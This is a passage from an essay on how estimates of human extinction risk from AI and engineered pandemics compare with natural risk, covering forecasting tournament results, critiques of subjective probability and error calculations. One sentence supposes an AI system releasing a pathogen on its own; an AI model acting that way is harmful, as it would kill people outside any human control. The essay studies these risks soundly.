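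"Other natural causes" is the XPT's non-anthropogenic category, which covers dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes but explicitly excludes natural pathogens. The two groups' medians for this category were almost identical, at 0.0043% for superforecasters and 0.004% for experts. Karger attributes this to the data on how often asteroids hit the Earth, which give everyone a similar starting point. Adding each group's median for natural pathogens gives a rough total of about 0.006% for superforecasters and 0.014% for experts, so the groups no longer agree when pathogens are included.

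Agreement also does not show that an estimate is right. The organisers gave participants background material that included earlier expert estimates, so both groups may have relied on the same sources. Their median for other natural causes is equivalent to about 1 in 18,000 a century. The survival record is also consistent with rates several times higher, so this figure too relies heavily on judgement.

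Superforecasters thought engineered pathogens were over five times as likely as natural ones to cause extinction, but slightly less likely to kill 10% of humanity (0.8% against 1%). The biorisk experts thought engineered pathogens were more likely to kill 10% of humanity as well (3% against 0.85%).

These pathogen figures are based on less evidence than the others in the table. The organisers worried that discussing how a disease could kill everyone might inspire someone to try it, so they asked about pathogens in separate surveys, without debate or written explanations. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. Between the surveys at the start and end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude, while the experts' rose slightly.

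Participants debated a milder event, a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams reports that teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts were 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts. Forecasters had lowered the historical figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better disease surveillance. Adjusting for these is reasonable, but even for natural disease the size of the adjustment is a judgement, and it lowers the estimate by a factor of roughly three to six.

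### How far individuals disagreed

Medians hide most of the disagreement. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to titotal.

A few eccentric answers could produce ranges like these, so it helps to ignore the extremes. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the 95th percentile of the XPT forecasts with the 5th, again without zeros. The ratio ranged from 66,500 to 489,000 across the categories of AI, nuclear weapons, other natural causes and all causes together.

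Superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about natural causes, as one would expect if data narrow the range of opinion, but the difference was modest. Their estimates for natural causes still varied by several orders of magnitude, even though the group medians matched closely. People can apparently reach very different estimates from the same asteroid record, perhaps because few have practice in distinguishing a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million.

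Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates together. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which makes the change harder to interpret. Karger recalled an expert citing Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replying that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. The superforecaster had a point about double counting, because if many experts take their numbers from the same book, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the book itself.

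Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may not have been persuaded because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. They note in support that the people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how much risk others would predict.

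People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risk. They may share a belief that civilisation is fragile, or they may be pessimistic by temperament. Karger thought the data could not distinguish between these two explanations.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%. If this skill carried over to predicting the future, it would be a reason to trust lower numbers. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting each other, perhaps because they are a small community that often discusses forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

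In a follow-up project, the institute tested whether more time would narrow the disagreement. It brought together 22 people, broadly half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at around 25%, and the sceptics put it at around 0.1%. Each person spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger said they came to understand each other's arguments but barely changed their estimates. Learning the answer to even the most informative question that could be settled by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

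The two sides agreed more than these numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction and the loss of half the population. Much of their dispute was therefore about when a disaster might come.

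### How wording changes the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Answering in percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from all causes and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then asked the same sample again in a different format. They showed respondents the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For AI it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Some accounts, including titotal's, mistakenly compare the 5% for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

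The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, probably played a part. In a later version, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" rather than any particular number.

Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction, since people rarely see percentages below 1% in daily life. Titotal also describes a kind of false humility. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may feel it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so give it a 5% chance. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Someone who did this for every unfamiliar danger would make them all look serious.

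However, examples of rare events can help. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez revised this to about 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, and nobody can look up the chance of extinction to check which format produces more accurate estimates.

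As of the 2024 interview, the researchers had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Both groups would probably change their answers less than the public did, because most experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But the public's answers changed so much that even a much weaker effect would matter. If the "1 in X" format lowered the superforecasters' answers by only a factor of 100, their median for AI extinction would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 26,000, which is near their median for natural causes, though the median for natural causes might fall too.

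### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with the results. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Each forecaster had assigned probabilities to a range of possible outcomes, and the table shows how much probability they gave to the outcome that occurred.

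| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages were 9.7% and 24.6%. The forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate all technology. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

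Among XPT participants, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of the various long-term risks, so the researchers could not use short-term accuracy, as they had hoped, to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. Members of the public who forecast more accurately did tend to give lower extinction risks, but that provides little evidence about the dispute between superforecasters and experts.

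Superforecasters' answers after the tournament suggest that foreseeing the pace of AI progress would have raised their risk estimates only to a limited extent. The organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, would arrive by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose about fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, six times the superforecasters' new figure. Most of the gap came from different views of what powerful AI would do once it existed.

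Participants made all these forecasts four years ago, before the release of ChatGPT. The institute contacted a few of them again in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most kept their estimates. It is unknown whether they would still do so after the advances since then. The next large group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

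### Forecasts of engineered pandemics

Estimates of extinction risk from engineered disease vary about as widely as those for AI. Williams compares Ord's 3.3% with 1% from the biorisk experts and 0.01% from both the superforecasters and Pamlin and Armstrong (2015). The outcomes and dates differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a 330-fold difference.

Titotal tries to estimate the risk from data rather than opinion by extending a trend in past terrorist attacks. In a record of more than 13,000 incidents over 50 years, the number of attacks falls off in a regular way as the death toll rises. Extending that line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover only about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the line has to be extended by another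 seven. A slight downward bend would make the result a thousand times smaller, and a new technology could make the trend irrelevant.

Questions about disasters smaller than extinction keep forecasters closer to what they know. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters on how large language models (LLMs) might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability, and for scenarios with safeguards in place.

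The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gives these expert medians:

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. So the experts thought policy could undo most of the added danger, and their estimate for 2028 is partly a forecast of whether governments and companies will act.

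Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model already matched them when the researchers tested it with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in April 2025. As in the XPT, people who knew the subject had underestimated the speed of AI progress. Based on their conditional answers, the risk for 2028 was therefore closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%, unless safeguards reduced it. However, the fivefold increase is a judgement and cannot be checked against any record of past epidemics.

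An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also very far from extinction. To turn the probability of such an epidemic into a probability of extinction, somebody has to estimate what share of these epidemics would go on to kill everyone, and the study did not include that estimate. At a constant 0.3% a year, the expected number of these epidemics is 0.3 a century. Ord's 1 in 30 would then require about one in nine of them to end in existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' 0.01% by 2100 would require only about one in 2,300 to end in extinction.

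In the XPT, the median biorisk expert gave extinction from engineered pathogens a 1% chance by 2100, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. Yet the experts' median forecast was zero bioweapons attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050, while superforecasters expected a small fraction of one. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Alternatively, the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own, or may have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

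## The argument that the two numbers cannot be compared

In 1921 the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight separately argued for a distinction between risk and uncertainty, and Sunstein defends it in *Knightian Uncertainty*. Under risk, people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, but under uncertainty they can't, even if they can list the outcomes. If extinction caused by AI is uncertain in this sense, any probability given for it is made up, and dividing it by a natural extinction rate produces a meaningless number.

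Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, developed an objection of this kind in a 2020 essay that started a long debate among effective altruists.

### Measured and unmeasured probabilities

Masrani's target was strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter far more than their effects in the near future. His main example set malaria charity against AI safety. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had imagined a donor called Shivani with $10,000 to give. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for about $3,500, so her gift would save about three people. They then supposed that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion (10^15) people are still to come. Shivani's gift is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so the expected number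 of lives it saves is:

10^15 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 100,000

On these figures, AI safety beats malaria nets by about 35,000 to 1. Masrani protested: "We're not comparing like with like!" His objection has three steps:

1. Some probabilities come from measurement, and others express only ignorance. Researchers worked out the malaria figure from field data, but nobody has measured the 0.001%.
2. The shared notation hides this. In an expected-value calculation, a measured probability looks the same as an invented one.
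3. People should therefore compare subjective probabilities only with other subjective probabilities. Masrani stated this rule in the online discussion of his essay, *A case against strong longtermism*.

The same objection applies to extinction risks. Toby Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is a judgement, unlike the survival bound, which comes from data. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani uses the claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing existential catastrophe as an example of a prediction that nobody can justify. He thinks relying on experts' credences doesn't help, because the choice of experts is arbitrary. He asks on what grounds a forecaster may ignore theologians who study the end of the world, since they are experts too.

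The first step separates knowledge from ignorance too sharply, because an estimate can be based on some knowledge without being a measurement. Masrani asks what probability anyone could write down for burning their mouth on tomorrow's tea. A person could count past burns, he says, but that would be measurement. Most tea drinkers have never counted, but they remember roughly how often it happens, and a guess from memory would probably be wrong by a factor of about three, not a thousand.

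A credence also comes to match the measured frequency as data accumulate. Suppose two people estimate how often an odd-looking die lands on three. One starts at 50%, but holds this view so loosely that it counts for only two rolls. The other starts at 90% and holds that view firmly enough for it to count for 100 rolls. They then watch 60,000 rolls, of which 10,000 are threes. The usual Bayesian formula adds the imagined rolls to the real ones:

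(1 + 10,000) / (2 + 60,000) ≈ 16.67%

(90 + 10,000) / (100 + 60,000) ≈ 16.79%

Both credences are now almost exactly 1 in 6. If the two people had seen no rolls, their credences would still be 50% and 90%. The evidence on natural extinction risk falls between these two cases. The survival record rules out high rates, but best estimates still vary tenfold depending on the prior. For AI, the available evidence reduces disagreement much less, and James Fodor's estimate is 200 times lower than Ord's. The amount of evidence varies, but in each case a person can state the result as a credence.

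Masrani has a good answer to one version of this reply, his correspondent's suggestion that subjective credences are useful if they correlate with objective probabilities. Masrani asked what they could correlate with when nobody has measurements from which to derive an objective probability. Forecasters normally respond by showing that they are well calibrated, but nobody can check their calibration on human extinction. This is a reason to distrust the number for AI, but that number can still have a clear meaning.

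Masrani is right that the notation doesn't show where a number came from, but forecasters can state the source themselves. They can also give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator could, for example, put the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at 25% to 50% instead of exactly 40%.

Masrani's rule also forbids less than it seems to. Every entry in Ord's table, including the natural total, is a credence, so comparing them follows the rule. The rule does forbid comparing the raw survival limit of 0.115% a century with a credence about AI. Making that comparison requires first choosing a prior and turning the limit into a credence. Masrani could fairly reply that this conversion adds no evidence about AI.

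### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Another of Masrani's arguments would make probabilities of technological disaster worthless however carefully people formed them. It comes from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) by the philosopher Karl Popper, and runs as follows:

1. What people come to know strongly affects the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict what people will come to know.
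3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper called the second step decisive. Anyone who could predict a discovery in full detail would already have made it. In *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch gave Walker the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could be a source of energy. Even if the forecaster had somehow learned about nuclear power, they might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they could not have foreseen the environmental movement's opposition to it.

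The dangers of AI and engineered pandemics depend heavily on future discoveries, including discoveries about how to control AI systems and stop diseases. Masrani concludes from this that their probabilities are unknowable. Popper wrote about predictions of what will happen, and Masrani extends his argument to predictions of how likely something is. He reasons that assigning probabilities means spreading them over a set of possible events, which we can't do for events we can't conceive of. He exempts conditional predictions, which are about what will happen if something else does.

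The argument is weakest when it is extended to probabilities. People can give an event a probability without being able to describe the discoveries that might lead to it. Deutsch argued in a 2011 talk that probability does not apply to the human future. A commenter on *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* replied that forecasters can set aside some probability for a "technological solution that does away with problem X". Forecasters can likewise give a probability that humans will be alive in 2100, because the answer will be yes or no whatever unimagined discoveries are made.

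Masrani also argues that probabilities over all possible futures are undefined, because there are infinitely many futures. He pictures an endless row of alternating white and black balls, where the black balls are futures in which humanity has died out. Half of the balls seem to be black, but if the same balls were rearranged with two black ones for every white one, two-thirds would seem to be black. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, he reports that the most common reaction to this argument was that it "proves too much".

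Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made that reply using the example of his Christmas party. The party could go in infinitely many ways, since his housemate might walk in and shout any whole number. By Masrani's reasoning, Daniel could not assign a probability to how many guests would come. In practice he ignores the shouting and thinks only about the number of guests. Someone estimating extinction risk can do the same, by sorting futures into those with humans and those without. This shows that a probability can exist, but not how to choose the right one. Another commenter pointed out that traders use subjective probabilities successfully, and that seatbelts are a sensible precaution against an unlikely event.

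Popper's argument faces the same difficulty, because future knowledge affects most things that people forecast. Daniel gave the example of climate change. Warming by 2100, and the harm it does, will depend on batteries, carbon capture and other technologies that nobody can foresee in detail, yet people still make useful climate forecasts. He concluded that predicting the climate and predicting the dangers of AI differ only in degree.

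Masrani disagrees in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. He argues that climate scientists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters extend trends, such as the growth of computing power. Trends eventually stop; a child who grows a foot a year, for example, will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani adds that he does not regard all predictions as equally useless and is attacking only long-term predictions about the human species.

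The difference between laws and trends does not separate natural risk from technological risk as sharply as the argument requires. Physical laws help scientists calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Natural extinction risk depends on knowledge too. Deutsch noted that even a prediction of Mars's orbit is correct only if nothing intervenes. Gravity determines an asteroid's path, but whether the asteroid kills everyone may depend on future methods of deflecting it or of growing food in the dark. If future knowledge makes the chance of an AI catastrophe unknowable, it also makes the natural risk that people will face this century unknowable to some extent.

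Popper's argument doesn't support a low estimate for AI either, because if technological risk is unknowable, nobody can justify calling it small. A forecaster in 1900 who failed to foresee nuclear power would also have failed to foresee nuclear war. Masrani's example of a completely nonsensical prediction was that artificial general intelligence would arrive within 50 years. That now looks like a poor choice, since AI has advanced faster than either the superforecasters or the experts in the XPT expected.

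### Three ways to support a probability

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a more modest case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They largely accept that unique events can have probabilities, but argue that the published probabilities for AI catastrophe lack support. They also argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction, deduction or subjective judgement.

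Induction starts from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and a different choice of past data might change their estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to match with past cases. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left it. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested they could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

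Deduction starts from a trusted model, as when a poker player calculates the odds of a hand from the cards in the deck. Estimates of asteroid risk combine deduction with induction. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate the frequency of large impacts that nobody has seen. They then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have tried a similar approach for AI, assuming that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the asteroid model, and it does not address the chance of losing control.

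This leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that XPT participants had written and found speculation that anyone might produce. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' middle half ran from a value too close to zero to see on the graph to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) repeats that probabilities of AI risk "lack meaningful epistemic foundations".

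Even if estimates of technological risk agreed more closely, they would not necessarily be better founded. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a survey question about AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human AI researchers had given answers from 0% to 100%. But the models had probably learned from much of the same writing, including estimates like Ord's, so their agreement may just reflect a number people often repeat.

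Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that the evidence on AI risk is weak, but using asteroids as the example makes the evidence on natural risk look stronger than it is. Nearly all of Ord's total for natural risk comes from supervolcanoes, for which the estimates are much less settled than those for asteroids.

They also concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no reference class is perfect. The estimates therefore remain probabilities as we move from car accidents to AI, but they become less reliable, and at some point perhaps too unreliable to use.

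### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can justify trust in an unexplained estimate of extinction risk, as it may for other forecasts. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because elections and alien landings have too little in common.

They also use the two most common ways of scoring forecasts to argue that a track record would not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event.

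| Score | If the event happens | If it does not happen | Better scores are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln *p* | ln(1 − *p*) | higher (at best 0) |
| Brier | (1 − *p*)² | *p*² | lower (at best 0) |

Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and does not happen. A forecaster who said "one in a million" gets an almost perfect score. One who said 1% overstated the risk by a factor of 10,000 but scores almost as well, with about −0.01 on the logarithmic scale or 0.0001 on the Brier scale (0 is perfect on both).

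In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never reports a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to make on the order of 10^8 forecasts with the logarithmic score, or 10^12 with the Brier score.

To see why, write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected advantage averages about ε/4 with the logarithmic score and ε²/3 with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is ε²/4, or 0.000025, and ε³/3, or about 0.00000033. Meanwhile, luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *n* scores has a random error of roughly √(0.1/*n*). The error shrinks to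 the size of F's advantage when:

*n* ≈ 0.1 / 0.000025² ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 (logarithmic)

*n* ≈ 0.1 / 0.00000033² ≈ 9 × 10^11 (Brier)

These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast *different* events. If they forecast the same events, as people in a tournament do, they get identical scores on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels. By the same kind of calculation, about 100,000 forecasts are then enough with either score, or about 1,000 if all the questions are about events with true probabilities below 1%.

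Larger exaggerations would show up even sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If the real chance were 1%, the probability that none happened would be only about 5% (0.99^300). With enough unlikely events, we could therefore tell who exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether a forecaster who does well on unlikely election results also understands AI, because nobody has 300 events that resemble human extinction by AI. The main obstacle is this missing reference class, and the scoring argument adds little to it.

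Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report just over 0.5%. That is about 5,000 times the lower figure, but it is not an exaggeration, because if half of such risks are 1%, about 0.5% of the feared events will happen.

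### Four complaints in one word

A critic who calls the two numbers "incommensurable" could be saying that they mean different things, rest on different evidence, have errors of different sizes or answer different questions, and these complaints have different consequences.

The difference in meaning does not prevent the comparison, because forecasters can restate a measured frequency as a credence and then compare both numbers with familiar events such as coin tosses. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is slightly lower than the chance of three heads in a row (1 in 8), and his 1 in 10,000 for nature is slightly lower than the chance of thirteen (1 in 8,192). The comparison makes sense even if both numbers are wrong.

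Two probabilities based on different evidence can still be compared, with care. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they have tossed 10,000 times and to a bent coin they have never tossed. The probabilities are equal, but ten heads in a row should hardly change the first and should greatly change the second. Reporting only the two probabilities leaves out important information about how much each should change with new evidence.

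Two estimates can also be compared when their errors differ in size, as long as the comparison includes those errors. A carpenter may measure a table to the millimetre and only guess that a ship on the horizon is between 50 and 300 metres long, but the ship is still longer. The order becomes uncertain when the ranges overlap. Fodor's estimate of existential risk from AI, 0.05%, equals the 1 in 2,000 that a flat prior gives for natural extinction over a century. Someone who takes both figures seriously cannot be sure which risk is larger.

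If the two numbers measure different things, they have to be restated before they can be compared. One mismatch is that the survival limit of 0.115% a century is an upper bound, a level of natural risk that the record makes hard to believe, while Ord's 10% for AI is his best guess. The counterpart to the limit would be the highest AI risk compatible with the evidence, but no survival record sets one. To compare best guesses, a forecaster needs a prior for the natural rate.

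The two numbers can also measure different outcomes, since the survival record is mainly about extinction and Ord's figure for AI is not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people who estimate the chance of "doom" from AI define it differently and have no standard method. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that estimates may differ because forecasters assume different safeguards or chances of recovery. Two forecasters could therefore report 1% and 10% without disagreeing.

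The least obvious mismatch is in how the estimates treat human countermeasures. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that estimates of asteroid risk usually leave out human action. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to prepare. Without human action, AI risk would be zero because there would be no AI. Forecasters could try to imagine AI becoming more capable while nobody makes it safer, but companies work on control and reliability anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are therefore entirely useless.

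That goes too far, because forecasters can say which response they are assuming. Ord, for example, gave one figure for humanity carrying on as it is and another that allows for the efforts he expects it to make. These assumptions are partly arbitrary, but stating them lets readers compare estimates that rest on the same ones.

The XPT removed several of these mismatches by asking the same people for the chance of extinction by 2100 from each cause, using one definition of extinction. All the answers were best guesses, and none assumed that people would do nothing. The superforecasters' median for AI was still about 90 times their median for natural causes other than disease, and the AI experts' median for AI was 750 times the experts' median for those natural causes.

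## How a single ratio misleads

The XPT ratios of about 90 and 750 each depend on a judgement about AI, which the survival record cannot supply. The record gives only a ceiling on natural risk. Call the ceiling *c*. Since *N* is at most *c*:

*T*/*N* ≥ *T*/*c*

The ceiling on *N* therefore sets a minimum for the ratio only once someone has chosen a value for *T*. No comparable evidence rules out a tiny *T*. Someone who puts technological risk at one in a million a century can accept every fossil date and still reject the dominance claim. The survival record sets no minimum for *N* either, so it cannot limit how large the ratio could be.

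### Dividing by a ceiling

The table divides three estimates of technological risk by three of the ceilings from the survival record.

| Technological estimate | Ceiling of 0.69% (200,000 years, one-in-a-million cut-off) | Ceiling of 0.115% (200,000 years, one-in-ten cut-off) | Ceiling of 0.0115% (genus *Homo*, one-in-ten cut-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (Ord, all human-made risks) | 24 | 145 | 1,450 |
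| 3% (AI experts in the XPT) | 4.3 | 26 | 260 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters on AI in the XPT) | 0.55 | 3.3 | 33 |

The largest ratio is about 2,600 times the smallest. The data-based ceilings on natural risk differ by a factor of 60 and the estimates of technological risk by a factor of 44, so the ceilings contribute slightly more to the spread. The technological estimates would contribute more if the table included individual forecasters, whose estimates for AI differ by far more than a factor of 44.

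The rows also cover different outcomes, causes and periods. Ord's 1 in 6 covers every kind of existential catastrophe from every human invention over a hundred years. The XPT figures cover only extinction from AI in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Scaling the 0.69% ceiling down to 78 years raises the smallest ratio from 0.55 to 0.71. Adding the superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens raises it to about 0.86.

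A ratio below 1 in this table does not mean that natural risk is greater. At 0.69% a century, humans would have had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so hardly anyone would offer that figure as a best estimate. The 0.55 means only that someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure for AI, and rules out only the most extreme natural rates, cannot yet say which risk is larger. The superforecasters' own medians for natural causes, including disease, add up to about 0.006%, or one-sixtieth of their figure for AI.

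Other data produce much larger ratios. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. If a mass extinction were certain to kill all humans, and no other natural event could, natural risk would be about 1 in 300,000 a century. The same three estimates would then give ratios from about 1,100 to 50,000. This figure for natural risk is probably too low, because species also die out between mass extinctions, as the mammal record shows. But anyone who wanted an impressive ratio could use it and truthfully say it came from the fossil record.

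### Putting errors on both numbers

A better approach is to give each estimate an error and work out how the errors affect the ratio. Suppose someone's median for natural risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and their median for technological risk is 1 in 100 per century, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Assume that both distributions are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, and that the errors are independent.

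On these assumptions, there is about a two-in-three chance that natural risk is between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 3,200, and the same chance that technological risk is between 0.1% and 10%. These inputs are illustrative but not far-fetched. Depending on the prior, the same survival record gave best estimates from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the XPT medians for AI were 0.38% and 3%.

Dividing two numbers means subtracting their logarithms, and independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares. In powers of ten, the ratio *T*/*N* therefore has:

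median = −2 − (−4) = 2

standard deviation = √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12

The median ratio is 10², or 100. The middle 90% of the distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the median, from 10^0.16 to 10^3.84, which is about 1.4 to 7,000. (Capping probabilities at 1 lowers the top of this range slightly.)

A ratio of 1 is 1.79 standard deviations below the median, so there is about a 96% chance that technological risk is greater than natural risk. There is an 81% chance that it is at least ten times as large, and a 19% chance that it is at least a thousand times as large. A person with these beliefs should be confident of the weakest form of the dominance claim, that technological risk is greater, and fairly confident that it is "much greater", but should think Ord's factor of a thousand is probably too high.

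The 96% figure depends on the medians. It would fall to 73% if the median for technological risk were 0.05%. It would fall to 50% if the comparison were with engineered pathogens alone, using the superforecasters' median of 0.01%, because the two medians would then be equal.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, which probably understates the case that technological risk is greater. Both estimates depend partly on how hard humans are to kill. Someone who underestimates people's ability to survive on stored food or in remote places will overestimate the danger from both a supervolcano and an engineered plague, and some of the error will cancel in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the ratio's 90% range narrows to about 4 to 2,700, and the chance that technological risk is greater rises to 99%.

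### Mean or median

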